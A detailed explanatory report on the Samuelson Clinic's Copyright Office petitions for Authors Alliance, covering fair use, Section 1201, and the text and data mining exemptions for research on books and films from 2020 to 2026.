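# The Samuelson Clinic's work on copyright, AI training and research access

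## The clinic, its client and the two legal questions

The Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic is a teaching law office at the University of California, Berkeley's law school, where students supervised by faculty lawyers represent public-interest clients in technology law matters. One client is Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who put access to their work ahead of profit. Since 2020 the clinic has asked the US Copyright Office, on behalf of Authors Alliance, to let university researchers break the encryption on books and films so that computers can search large collections of them for patterns, a method known as text and data mining (TDM). In 2023 Authors Alliance also told the Office that training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use, the US rule that makes some copying lawful without permission. The TDM requests raise legal questions about both breaking encryption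 and copying, while the AI argument concerns only copying.

### How the clinic began and how it works

In January 1999 the law professor Lawrence Lessig went to court on behalf of an internet publisher, Eric Eldred, to challenge a statute that had added twenty years to copyright terms. Lessig toured law schools looking for support, and some Berkeley students volunteered. They ended up posting research to an open online forum at Harvard, without a supervisor or a client. Schultz (2024), in *Pam Samuelson and the Emergence of the Technology Law and Policy Clinical*, recalls how frustrating this was, especially when friends in the school's death penalty and human rights clinics had both. When the students proposed a technology clinic, they met considerable doubt. Technology law looked like business law, and sceptics asked whether students would end up working for startups. Pamela Samuelson,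 a copyright scholar on the faculty, took up their cause. The final plan ruled out companies, investors and profit-minded inventors as clients, and the faculty approved the clinic in 2000.

Schultz was one of those students, co-directed the clinic from 2007 to 2013, and wrote the article for a symposium in Samuelson's honour, so the account is friendly. A contemporary announcement by the Markle Foundation (2000) records a start-up grant of $300,000, on top of a $2 million endowment from Samuelson and her husband, the entrepreneur Robert Glushko. The clinic was to take its first clients that autumn, with Samuelson as an adviser. In *Looking Back (and Ahead!) at the Samuelson Clinic's 25th Anniversary*, Hall (2026) names Deirdre Mulligan as the founding director and calls such clinics "part classroom, part law office".

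The students act as lead attorneys, and experienced practitioners supervise them. Much of the work consists of amicus briefs, which are arguments that someone outside a lawsuit files to inform the court. Another large part is the Copyright Office rulemaking that grants exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. Schultz says this rulemaking suits clinics well because libraries, teachers and scholars rarely have the time and money for it, and because students get to build a case from the start. They find the facts, draft the request, answer the opposition and sometimes argue before the officials. By Schultz's count, technology clinics around the country have won dozens of exemptions this way.

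Three faculty lawyers have led the Berkeley clinic's copyright work. Berkeley Law's 2023–24 annual report on its clinics lists Catherine Crump as director, Erik Stallman as associate director and Jennifer Urban as director of policy initiatives. Crump specialises more in constitutional law than in copyright. Stallman previously worked on copyright and telecommunications as a policy counsel at Google, and has a research interest in copyright and machine learning. Urban was listed as the clinic's director in the 2013 programme for a conference session on intermediary liability research.

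### Authors Alliance and Pamela Samuelson

Authors Alliance grew out of the dispute over Google Books. In the 2000s Google set out to scan millions of library books and make them searchable. Publishers and the Authors Guild, the main US writers' association, sued. The parties proposed a settlement of more than 300 pages that would have covered authors as a class. According to Schultz, Samuelson was among the first to point out that the Guild mostly represented commercial writers, while academic authors often cared more about being read than about earning income. She led the founding of Authors Alliance in 2014 as a second voice for authors in court and in policy debates. The Copyright Society lists her as co-founder and chair of the board, and describes the organisation's purpose as promoting the public interest in access to knowledge.

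Samuelson is the clinic's namesake and donor, and she chairs its client. She and the clinic's students also wrote amicus briefs together in the software dispute between Oracle and Google. More than 70 scholars signed their Supreme Court brief on the merits.

Even so, a statement by the clinic, Authors Alliance or Samuelson is not a statement by the other two. The clinic's filings state its clients' positions, and it has many clients. Berkeley Law reported, for instance, that the clinic urged California, on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union's arm in the state, to prohibit AI uses that endanger vulnerable communities, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. That position can't be attributed to Authors Alliance just because the clinic also represents it. Authors Alliance can file comments with or without the clinic as counsel, and Samuelson commits neither organisation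 when she publishes under her own name. But because the three overlap, their agreement on a point of copyright law is weaker support for it than agreement among three unconnected parties would be.

### Fair use

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and fair use is the most important limit on that right. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, which a judge weighs together in each case:

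1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copied work (a novel enjoys stronger protection than a factual report);
3. how much of the work the user took, in quantity and in importance;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value, or market harm for short.

Courts do not decide fair use by counting the factors on each side. Copying the whole of a creative work can still be fair use, as the federal appeals court in New York held in 2014. It ruled for HathiTrust, a group of libraries that had scanned millions of books so that users could search for the pages where a word appears.

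Courts count market harm only when it comes from the copy taking the original's place, so sales lost to a savage review do not count. They also consider what would happen if many people copied in the same way. Lost licence fees are harder to assess. If it were enough for an owner to complain that the user should have paid for a licence, no unpaid use would ever be fair. Courts have therefore tended to count only licensing markets that already exist or are likely to develop, though owners and users seldom agree on how likely that is.

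Courts use the word "transformative" when they assess the purpose of a use. In a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court asked whether a new work merely replaces the original or adds something with a further purpose or different character. The more transformative the use, the less other considerations, such as commercial gain, weigh against it. Over the following decades, some lower courts stretched this idea so far that a new meaning or look could nearly settle whether a use was fair.

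The Supreme Court limited it in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid $400 to use the picture once, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol, and Warhol made a series of portraits from it. When Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed another portrait from the series to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the purpose and character of this use favoured Goldsmith. The photograph and the portrait had both served, in substance, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, and the foundation's use was commercial. Warhol's new style and message were relevant but not enough on their own. When a copy shares the original's purpose and is used commercially, the user needs some further justification for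 copying. A parodist, for example, has one because mocking a song requires borrowing from it.

Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had given almost no weight to what an artist does to the source, and that much of art history consists of such borrowing. The holding is fairly narrow. The Court ruled only on the magazine licence, not on whether Warhol had made the portraits lawfully or whether a museum could show them. But its method matters well beyond art, because a judge now has to identify the particular use in dispute and compare its purpose with that of the original. Much of any fair use argument is therefore about how to describe the use. Counting words across ten thousand novels plainly has a different purpose from reading them, but the description is much more open to dispute when a machine learns from novels and can then write prose of its own.

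### Section 1201: the lock as a separate offence

Suppose a literary scholar buys a novel as an e-book and wants to use a program to measure how much of the dialogue female characters speak. The program cannot read the encrypted file, so the scholar must remove the encryption and make an unencrypted copy. That copy may well be fair use because it serves research, nobody reads it in place of the novel, and the publisher loses no sale. But breaking the encryption can still be unlawful. If the scholar had scanned a paper copy of the novel, only the fair use question would have come up.

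The reason is Section 1201, which Congress added to copyright law in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary in its 2024 rule on exemptions, the section generally forbids bypassing a technical measure, such as encryption, that keeps people from opening a copyrighted work. DOTmed, a trade publication for the medical equipment business, explained that the ban applies even when the intended use would not infringe copyright, unless there is an exemption. A court may award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if every unlocked book counts as one act, the minimum for a collection of ten thousand e-books is $2 million.

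Courts disagree on how far the ban reaches. In an early case, the clinic filed amicus briefs for Consumers Union, a consumer group, supporting the position of Skylink, whose universal remote controls could open another company's garage doors. A federal appeals court ruled for Skylink in 2004 and required a "nexus" between the broken lock and copyright infringement. On that reading, our scholar might be safe. But the appeals court for the western states, which covers Berkeley, rejected the nexus requirement in 2010, in a dispute over a program that played the game *World of Warcraft* automatically. A university lawyer in California would be unlikely to advise relying on the Skylink ruling, so the scholar's remaining option is the exemption process.

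### The three-year rulemaking

Congress wrote a few permanent exemptions into the statute, including one for encryption research, and provided for a rulemaking every three years to consider others. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the tenth and current round, sets out the test. Users must show that the ban on circumvention harms their ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to do so within three years. Officials also weigh the availability of the works, including for archives and education, the effect of locks on scholarship and comment, and the effect of unlocking on the market. A use that infringes copyright cannot support an exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, must therefore judge whether a proposed use is probably fair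 use, though that judgment does not bind a court.

A round begins with petitions. A petition for a new exemption can be short. It names the works, the devices or services that hold them, the purpose, the users and the obstacle, and the legal argument comes later. The Office then groups the requests into classes and publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking. In the current round, petitions were due on 24 August 2026 and the Office published its notice on 28 October.

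Three rounds of written comments follow. Supporters file first and must present their whole case, including legal arguments and evidence. Opponents then respond. In the third round, supporters may reply to their opponents' arguments but may not raise new issues or evidence, so nearly everything depends on their first filing. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investment newsletter, gives this cycle's deadlines as 7 December 2026, 22 February 2027 and 22 March 2027. For a student team, the first deadline falls at the end of the autumn term.

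In the spring, the Office then holds public hearings by video on points it finds unclear. It may follow up with written questions to particular participants, often about the wording of a possible exemption. The Register consults the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and writes a recommendation with proposed text. The Librarian of Congress considers it and adopts the final rule; the last one came out on 28 October 2024. These exemptions cover only the act of breaking the lock. The Librarian cannot exempt the makers and sellers of unlocking tools, and a researcher who breaks a lock lawfully can still infringe copyright by what they do with the copy afterwards.

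Exemptions lapse after three years unless somebody asks for renewal. Since the seventh round, the U.S. Copyright Office has had a short renewal procedure in which the petitioner explains in a paragraph or two why the need continues, and swears that no material change in law or fact has undermined the original record. The exemption is then renewed unless an opponent brings "meaningful opposition", which means evidence, rather than speculation, of something new, such as a technical development, a new business model or a change in case law. If the opposition succeeds, the exemption has to go through all the rounds of comment again. A court decision that narrows fair use could therefore also cause researchers to lose an exemption, even if the case had nothing to do with locks.

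The renewal procedure is easy for petitioners, but the Office does review what they submit. In 2015 Authors Alliance joined the film scholar Bobette Buster and others in a filing for an exemption for multimedia e-books. By 2023 the Office was remarking that petitioners had repeatedly said Buster was still working on an e-book series without giving any detail about its progress, and it suggested that future petitioners provide some. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* records 43 renewal petitions in the current round. Of the existing exemptions, only the one for repairing medical devices failed to qualify for the short procedure. Gayed reports that a manufacturers' association had filed sworn declarations from device executives, and that the Office thought this new evidence might make the old record unreliable. Renewed exemptions will run from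 October 2027 to October 2030.

It is uncertain who will sign the next rule. President Donald Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in May 2025, then moved to dismiss the Register, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after her office published a draft report on AI training and fair use. Perlmutter sued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed her to stay for now, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026). The administration has kept pressing an appeals court to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

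Congress may also change the offices themselves. Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026) describes a bill that passed the House on 8 June and went to the Senate. Under the bill, congressional leaders would appoint the Librarian and the president would appoint the Register. Mullin (2026) wrote about the bill for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group on whose board Samuelson has served. That article, *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, adds that the bill would move the power to grant exemptions from the Librarian to the Register. The Register, who now recommends exemptions, would then grant them as a presidential appointee. Supporters answer that much of the Office's work is already executive in nature.

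## 2020 to 2021: permission to unlock books and films for research

Authors Alliance first asked for the research exemptions in September 2020, in the eighth of these three-year rounds. The Library Copyright Alliance, which represents American library associations, and the American Association of University Professors joined the petition. Two clinic students, Jason Francis and Alistair McIntyre, helped prepare it under Catherine Crump and a teaching fellow, Gabrielle Daley. When it announced the filing, Authors Alliance asked researchers who had run into digital locks to come forward, because the Copyright Office would want facts as well as legal arguments.

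The petitioners filed their full case on 14 December, according to Authors Alliance (2020), with 14 letters from researchers. Dan Sinykin, a literary scholar at Emory University, wanted to find out how the growth of publishing conglomerates since the 1950s had affected American fiction. Eric Hoyt of the University of Wisconsin-Madison wanted to trace the development of film and television style through framing, shot length, colour and brightness. Both needed a corpus, a collection of works large enough for a computer to find patterns in it.

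### Why researchers could not do without unlocking

Opponents answered that researchers already had other ways to build a corpus. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021), which sets out the recommendation of the Register, Shira Perlmutter, and her reasons for it, reviews these alternatives. Publishers pointed to HathiTrust's digital library. Only researchers at member institutions could use it, and membership cost even the libraries with the smallest budgets an average of $7,146 a year. All computing had to run on HathiTrust's own servers, which had limited capacity. Because the books came from university libraries, the collection had plenty of academic monographs but few romances or science fiction novels.

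Researchers could also scan printed books themselves, but they had to cut off the binding, scan the pages, run text-recognition software and correct its mistakes. No comparable library existed for films, and recording the screen during playback lowered the picture quality. David Bamman, a Berkeley researcher who studies violence in films, testified that his measurements used the image's colour values as well as the subtitles and needed high precision. Opponents called such difficulties "mere inconveniences". Perlmutter disagreed, finding that they could rule out a project for many researchers.

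Unlocking e-books is only part of the work of preparing them for analysis. *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024), a report for Authors Alliance based on about 40 interviews, describes a scholar who bought tens of thousands of e-books, unlocked them and removed everything except the literary text. The scholar estimated that this took a thousand hours.

### The fair use argument

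The petitioners argued that the copying was likely to be fair use, relying mainly on two rulings of the federal appeals court in New York. The search tool in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) gave users page numbers and word counts but none of the text. The court held that the tool served a different purpose from the books and did not replace them. The court also relied on the libraries' extensive precautions against a leak.

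*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case, went further. For each search, Google displayed up to three snippets from a book, none longer than an eighth of a page, and it permanently hid some passages. It also offered a tool that charted how often a word appeared in books from different periods. The court found all of this fair, but said the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

The argument for text and data mining applies these rulings to researchers:

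1. Researchers copy the works to produce information about them, such as counts and trends, whereas people read or watch the originals for what they express. The copying is therefore transformative.
2. The research is noncommercial.
3. A program that measures whole novels or films needs whole copies, so taking the entire work is reasonable.
4. Nobody who wants to watch a film would settle for a statistical analysis of it, so the research takes no sales from the original.
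5. If the copies are secure, they can't leak out and compete with the originals either.
6. The copying is therefore likely to be fair use.

One fair use factor went against the petitioners because novels and films are creative works, but Perlmutter gave it little weight. She accepted that the research was noncommercial and likely transformative, but rejected the petitioners' larger claim that the case law had already settled the matter. The two rulings had approved particular systems with particular safeguards, so she had to compare each feature of the proposed research with those systems.

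### The publishers' and studios' objections

The Association of American Publishers (AAP) and the Software and Information Industry Association opposed the exemption for books. The bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption opposed the exemption for films, as did a coalition of copyright owners called the Joint Creators. The opponents relied on a 2018 ruling by the New York appeals court against TVEyes, a service that let customers search recorded television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court considered the service at least somewhat transformative but ruled that it was not fair use. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which supported the exemptions, replied that TVEyes had given its customers access to virtually all of Fox's programming, whereas the exemptions would let only researchers and people checking their work view the material.

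The hardest question in the case became how much of the works researchers would see, partly because the petitioners changed their answer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2021) lists three clinic students who appeared for Authors Alliance on 7 April 2021: Ziyad Alghamdi, Tait Anderson and Erin Moore. Their supervisor, Erik Stallman, told officials at the hearing that researchers would not be able to view the full text of books through the corpus. Nine days later the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) asked both sides to comment on wording that would forbid researchers to view the works at all. The petitioners replied that such a ban "would comprehensively undermine" the research, because scholars have to check a program's results against the works. For instance, a program that detects violence by colour might mistake a red dress for blood, and somebody has to look at the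 frame to find out.

On 5 August Stallman, Crump and Bamman met the officials and demonstrated a research project to explain why this access mattered. The publishers' and studios' lawyers had their own meeting six days later, and found the letter describing the demonstration only afterwards. In their account of that meeting, the AAP and the Motion Picture Association (AAP and MPA, 2021) called the proposal "a continually moving target" and asked the Office to disregard the demonstration. Their procedural complaint was fair, because the petitioners had withdrawn a central assurance after three rounds of written comments and a hearing. Perlmutter acknowledged that opponents had had no real opportunity to respond.

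They also raised a serious legal objection. Neither HathiTrust nor Google had let its users open a whole book, so giving researchers access to full texts would go beyond both rulings. Authors Alliance replied that the universities would already own ordinary copies, and that anyone who wanted to read or watch a work would use those instead of files formatted for machines. Perlmutter's solution was to let researchers look at the works only to verify their findings. She concluded that, with that limit, the copies would not replace the originals.

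The publishers argued that free copying would undercut a licensing market that was "nascent, but growing". They cited RightFind, which licenses the full text of journal articles for mining. The petitioners pointed out that opponents had shown no licences on offer for the popular fiction and films the researchers wanted to study. They added that if a merely potential market were enough, owners could block research by never offering a licence.

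Perlmutter took from *HathiTrust* the rule that lost licence fees count only when the use substitutes for the original work. A table of word frequencies does not substitute for a novel, so she did not need to decide how developed the licensing market was. Her use of this rule is probably the most disputable step in her reasoning, because it would defeat the publishers' objection even if they began licensing novels for mining on a large scale. A court that gives more weight to working licence markets might not go so far.

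The most detailed dispute was over security. The original proposal had no security requirement, and the revised version required only "reasonable" measures. A corpus might hold thousands of unlocked works, so a single breach could release them all. Publishers wanted universities to meet federal standards for highly sensitive information and to delete the corpus when a project ended. The studios wanted copyright owners to write the rules themselves. Authors Alliance warned that such requirements could shut out institutions unable to meet them, and said that some, such as a physically separate server, were impracticable, but it agreed that researchers should have to consult their university's IT office.

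Perlmutter would not leave security to each researcher's judgment, but she found too little evidence in the record to write a technical standard. She therefore borrowed from the Google Books case, where Google had protected the scanned books with the same measures it used for its own confidential information. Universities would have to protect their copies as they did their own confidential information, unless they and the copyright owners agreed on other measures.

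The result was in doubt until late in the process. At the August meeting with the publishers and studios, officials asked whether they would negotiate with the researchers if the Office refused the exemption. In her recommendation, Perlmutter found that the petitioners had not shown that the market harm factor favoured them. She concluded that the research as a whole was likely to be fair use only after adding her own limits. Her fair use finding therefore depends on those limits, and a researcher who ignores them loses the benefit of that finding as well as the permission to break the lock.

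### What the 2021 rule permitted

The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in October 2021, and the exemptions took effect on 28 October. The rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021), contains one exemption for motion pictures and one for literary works, with nearly identical conditions:

- The person who breaks the lock must be a researcher affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education, or a student or IT employee of that institution acting at the researcher's direction. The institution must hold accreditation and legal authority to teach, admit secondary school graduates, and offer a bachelor's degree or at least a two-year programme that counts towards one.
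- The sole purpose must be to use text and data mining on a corpus for scholarly research and teaching.
- Films must be on an encrypted DVD or Blu-ray disc, or available for digital download. Books and other texts must be in electronic form. Computer programs do not qualify, and neither do compilations that someone has put together specifically for text and data mining.
- The institution must have acquired each copy lawfully, and must either own it or hold a licence with no time limit on access.
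- The person who breaks the lock may view or listen to the works in the corpus solely to verify the research findings.
- The institution must use effective security measures to stop anyone from downloading the works or passing them on. Only the researcher's own team may have access, along with researchers at other institutions of higher education who need it solely to collaborate on the research or replicate it.
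- "Effective" measures are those that interested copyright owners and institutions have agreed on. Where no agreement exists, the institution must use the measures that protect its own highly confidential information, and must describe them to any owner of a work in the corpus who makes a reasonable request.

The petitioners had also asked for independent libraries, archives and museums to qualify, but Perlmutter left them out because all the evidence came from universities. The studios had wanted to limit the film exemption to DVDs that the institution owned, but the rule also covered Blu-ray discs and downloads. The rule excluded ready-made compilations for text and data mining, which left the publishers some of the licensing market they had been defending.

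In *Librarian of Congress Grants 1201 Exemption to Enable Text Data Mining Research*, Authors Alliance called the result "a huge victory" and thanked the clinic for its work. It also noted that libraries generally license e-books rather than own them, so a researcher may have to read each title's licence to learn whether the exemption covers it.

### The rule applied to a film scholar's DVDs

DVDs are simpler, because a library that buys one normally owns it. A scholar at an accredited state university might want to measure 3,000 films by computer to find out whether shots in Hollywood films have become shorter since 1980. The scholar would qualify, as would students who unlock the discs under the scholar's direction, but a curator at an independent film museum with the same question would not.

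The university library owns 2,600 of the films on DVD, and those can go into the corpus. The scholar personally owns another 300, which do not qualify, but the scholar could first give them to the library. The last 100 are available only by streaming or on loan from another university. They do not qualify either, because the rule covers downloads but not streams, and Perlmutter's recommendation excludes rented and borrowed copies.

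The students copy the films to a university server. Copyright owners and universities had not agreed on a security standard when the rule came out, so the server needs the same protection that the university gives to, for example, medical and payroll records. The university must describe that protection to any studio that has films in the corpus and asks about it.

The program then finds the cuts in each film and calculates the average shot length. For one thriller it reports 95 seconds, which looks wrong. The scholar may open the unlocked file to check whether the program missed cuts in dark scenes, because that is verification. To watch the film for its plot, the scholar would have to use the library's DVD. It is less clear whether the scholar could have watched samples beforehand to design the program, since there were no findings to verify yet. HathiTrust's research policy expressly lets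 scholars consult passages to develop their algorithms, but the 2021 rule has no such wording.

A colleague at another university may have access to the corpus to check the results or work on the same study. But under the 2021 rule, if the colleague wanted to use the same films for a new project, such as studying how much of the dialogue goes to women, the colleague's university had to obtain its own copies and unlock every one again. The Office loosened this limit in 2024.

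## 2023 to 2026: sharing research collections and renewing the exemptions

The 2021 rule let outsiders use a corpus only for collaboration or replication. Hoyt Long's lab at the University of Chicago had built one corpus of general American fiction and another of novels by African-American writers. The rule did little to help the scholars elsewhere who kept asking to use them for their own projects, such as studying how fiction represents climate. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 recommendation, again by Shira Perlmutter, quotes Long's explanation that the lab had neither the expertise nor the staff to join all of their projects.

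The meaning of "collaboration" was also unclear. Another researcher, Mark Algee-Hewitt, wrote that the word might cover teams sharing a grant, teams that discover they are working on similar books, or even discussions at a conference. His group had therefore been "exceptionally cautious about sharing in-copyright material with any collaborators at all". Young scholars who moved to another university risked losing access to their own projects.

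### The request to share

In September 2023 Authors Alliance announced that it had petitioned to renew and expand the two exemptions. The American Association of University Professors and the Library Copyright Alliance joined again. Nobody opposed renewal for books, according to Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Recommends Renewal of the Existing Text Data Mining Exemptions* (2023). The bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption opposed it for films, arguing that researchers could now buy licensed products, but the Copyright Office proposed to renew both.

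The expansion had to go through the full rounds of comment. The petitioners wanted universities to be able to share a corpus with researchers at other nonprofit universities for independent research and teaching, provided those researchers also complied with the exemption.

Their letters from researchers described what it cost to build a corpus. Allison Cooper of Bowdoin College spent $6,500 of a $100,000 grant on buying and unlocking DVDs, and most of the grant on assembling a collection of close-ups. Henry Alexander Wermer-Colan's team at Temple University built a corpus of banned books, and describing and standardising the texts cost tens of thousands of dollars. Rachael Samberg and Timothy Vollmer wrote that a second scholar who bought the same works would still have to pay thousands of dollars to unlock and check them.

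The people who wrote these letters wanted the change, and Authors Alliance already worked closely with the field. Authors Alliance (2024) reported completing a Mellon Foundation-funded project to help researchers in the field understand their legal rights. Perlmutter accepted the letters' account of costs, but this did not always help the petitioners.

At the hearing on 17 April 2024, Erik Stallman appeared for Authors Alliance with three clinic students, Zhudi Huang, Matthew Dongkyun Cha and Christian Howard-Sukhil. Howard-Sukhil had earlier drafted the Authors Alliance report on text and data mining, which lists the limits on sharing among the things a better exemption would change. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript, officials began by asking how sharing would work in practice. David Hansen, the executive director of Authors Alliance, described two arrangements. The university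 could keep the corpus on its server and let outsiders log in, or it could send them a copy.

Emily Sherwood of the University of Rochester used the first arrangement. Her library's platform let a researcher invite outsiders to work on particular films but did not let the outsiders download them. John Bell of Dartmouth College explained that some projects needed the second arrangement because analyses like his required many graphics processors, which the university holding the films might not have.

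David Bamman, the Berkeley researcher who had also testified in 2021, supported sharing because other scholars might not be able to buy the same versions of the films. His team had digitised about 2,500 DVDs. Another scholar who bought the same titles might get a director's cut or a widescreen version, so data about who appears in each frame would no longer match. Some discs were also hard to find.

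### The dispute over security

The Association of American Publishers (AAP), an international association of scientific publishers and the bodies that license disc encryption opposed the expansion. So did a coalition of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the Recording Industry Association of America and the News/Media Alliance.

The coalition mainly worried that unlocked works would spread from one university to the next. It argued that people far from the original project would know less about the rules and have less reason to protect "an asset they were simply given". The scientific publishers added that the petitioners had not explained how they would deal with the risk of piracy.

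Opponents also argued that universities were not following the existing rule. While comments were open, the AAP and the MPA wrote to universities asking how they protected their corpora. The AAP said it had contacted ten institutions and that none had confirmed any safeguards for unlocked books. The University of Virginia replied that it knew of no such corpus on its campus. Emory University replied that the MPA had not identified any of its own films that Emory had unlocked.

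Authors Alliance and its partners said in the reply the clinic filed for them that only copyright owners had the right to ask, and that trade associations were not owners. They also called the letters badly aimed, because the MPA had written to scholars who studied texts, the AAP to scholars who studied films, and some recipients did not use the exemption at all. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency called the letters' timing, targeting and tone "disturbing".

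The petitioners also described safeguards in use. Berkeley kept its servers on isolated networks with intrusion detection, and Bowdoin's network had annual security audits. Hansen testified that he knew of no breach of any research corpus. That evidence is useful but limited, because only a few teams had used the exemptions, and for less than three years. The opponents also fairly objected that the rule let only the owner of a work in a corpus ask about security, but did not require universities to disclose which works a corpus contained.

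### Whether researchers could buy a licence instead

The AAP said that the market for text and data mining licences had been "rapidly developing" since 2021. It again cited RightFind, the journal article service, and added press reports of two licensing deals for generative AI. The petitioners replied that none of this suited their research. A licence for journal articles does not help someone studying novels, and an AI company's deal with a publisher does not give a literary scholar a way to obtain a particular set of books.

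Perlmutter agreed. She found no evidence that RightFind had become a serious alternative to unlocking, since its range was still narrow. She also repeated her 2021 view that lost licence fees count only when a use substitutes for the original. Her factual finding is easier to defend than her legal view, but the facts could change. If publishers began to license large collections of modern fiction on terms universities could afford, the researchers would have to rely much more on the disputed legal rule.

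### Watching, annotating and using AI

Both sides also wanted the Office to clarify how closely researchers could look at the works. The 2021 rule let researchers view a work only to verify their findings, but some projects need a person to view it first. Sherwood gave the example of early portrayals of LGBTQIA people in film and television. Dialogue does not always reveal that a character is queer, so somebody has to watch and record what they see. Howard-Sukhil had marked up texts by hand for a project that required judgments about what was happening in a story.

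The publishers wanted a tighter limit that allowed viewing only to verify statistical findings. The coalition's lawyer, Robert Rotstein, argued that annotating a film uses its expression, and that unauthorised annotations can infringe copyright. Perlmutter sided with the researchers, calling the old limit "overly restrictive" and proposing to let them view works "solely to conduct text and data mining research or teaching". A scholar may watch scenes to label them or to design a program, but still may not watch a film from the corpus for pleasure.

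The petitioners and their opponents disagreed about AI. Bamman testified that machine learning models were central to this research. Researchers can, for example, use a model that predicts the next word in a sentence to measure how predictable a novel is. Bamman also used face recognition to study how 40 years of Hollywood films represented race and gender. Opponents feared that universities would use their corpora to train generative AI, or give them to companies that would. The petitioners answered that "generative AI" was too vague a term to put in the rule, and that a ban could end legitimate research.

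Perlmutter left AI out of the rule's wording but explained that researchers may use any tool, including AI, as long as they are conducting scholarly text and data mining research or teaching. On her reading, they may not unlock works to compile training data for generative AI systems, or reuse an existing corpus for that purpose. She did not decide whether such training is fair use.

The exemption would probably cover a team that trains a small language model on the novels in its corpus to measure their predictability, because the team is studying the novels. If the team then released the model for other people to write stories with, it would be much harder to argue that the work was still only research on the corpus.

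In the same proceeding, Perlmutter rejected a petition, filed by Jonathan Weiss rather than Authors Alliance, for an exemption to study bias in generative AI systems. She found that the platforms' terms of service, not Section 1201, restricted such research on AI trustworthiness.

### Access but no copies

Perlmutter reviewed the court decisions since 2021, including the Supreme Court's Warhol ruling, and concluded that her earlier fair use analysis still held. She found independent research at a second university just as noncommercial and transformative as research at the first. The difference was in market harm, which she assessed separately for Hansen's two arrangements.

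Perlmutter reasoned that the risk of piracy hardly grows if outsiders log in to a secure server and cannot download anything. She saw more risk in sending copies. Cha had testified that universities already had standards for transmitting sensitive data, but Perlmutter found such general assurances too vague. The petitioners said that both universities would be responsible for security but did not explain how this would work, and their proposal set no limit on how many universities could receive a corpus or pass it on. Perlmutter concluded that giving access was likely to be fair use and that distributing copies was likely not to be.

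The Commerce Department's agency had favoured sharing on the petitioners' terms. Bell's problem was real, and Perlmutter's answer did not solve it. But she objected mainly to the missing safeguards, so a future proposal that limited who could receive the collections and set out each university's duties might fare better.

Perlmutter also had to decide whether the ban on breaking locks was causing the researchers' difficulties. Most of the letters suggested that preparing a corpus cost far more than unlocking it, which weakened the petitioners' case, and she found that they had not shown the ban to be the cause. She recommended the change anyway, because the wording of the 2021 exemptions had kept outsiders from using existing corpora. These findings are hard to reconcile, since an exemption's limits matter only because the ban applies to anyone who exceeds them. The petitioners had made much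 the same argument.

On one point, Perlmutter allowed more than the petitioners had requested. They had proposed that outside researchers comply with the exemption themselves, and the Commerce Department's agency took this to include having lawfully acquired copies. She saw no need for the second university to buy the works if its researchers only logged in to the first university's server.

Her 2021 recommendation had mentioned universities circulating unlocked copies to collaborators, which could have been read as permitting the practice. She now explained that the 2021 rule had allowed only access, even for collaborators.

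The rule that took effect in October 2024 followed Perlmutter's recommendation and widened universities' duty to answer questions about security. Trade associations may now ask on behalf of their members, and an owner needs only a reasonable belief that a corpus contains their work. A university must also disclose whether it has a security agreement with particular owners, but not the details. Perlmutter cautioned that a two-week deadline for answers might be unreasonable, as might questions from a writers' association about a film project. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) lists the broader duty as one of the three main changes, alongside wider access and the freedom to view and annotate works.

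### The rule applied to two universities

Suppose the film scholar from the earlier example now has 2,900 unlocked films on a server at University A. A colleague at University B wants to know how much of the dialogue women speak. Since 2024, University A may give the colleague a login for this new project, as long as University B is also an accredited nonprofit institution. University B does not have to own any of the films.

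The colleague connects securely and runs a program on University A's server. Where the program can't identify the speaker, the colleague may watch the scene and label the speaker by hand. At the end, the colleague takes away a table showing how many minutes each character speaks, which should be safe because the table contains no part of a film. Downloading even one film would break the conditions.

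Now suppose University B has 400 films of its own on a separate server. The two scholars decide to work together and want all the films in one place, but they can't send each other files, because that would be distribution, even between collaborators. They could give each other logins, run the same program on both servers and combine the tables. If University A's server is too slow for the program, University A has to add computing power, or University B has to acquire and unlock the films for itself.

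The colleague also depends on University A's goodwill. The rule permits universities to open a corpus to outsiders but does not require them to, and the colleague's project stops if University A shuts down the server. University A takes on work and risk for somebody else's research, because it remains responsible for security and has to answer the studios' questions.

### The 2026 renewal

By the end of 2024, a peer-reviewed article had relied on the exemptions, the first that Authors Alliance knew of. Less than two years later, Authors Alliance had to show again that the exemptions were still needed. Its *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), dated 24 August, covers literary works and lists the clinic as counsel, with Stallman as the contact. The Library Copyright Alliance is the only other petitioner.

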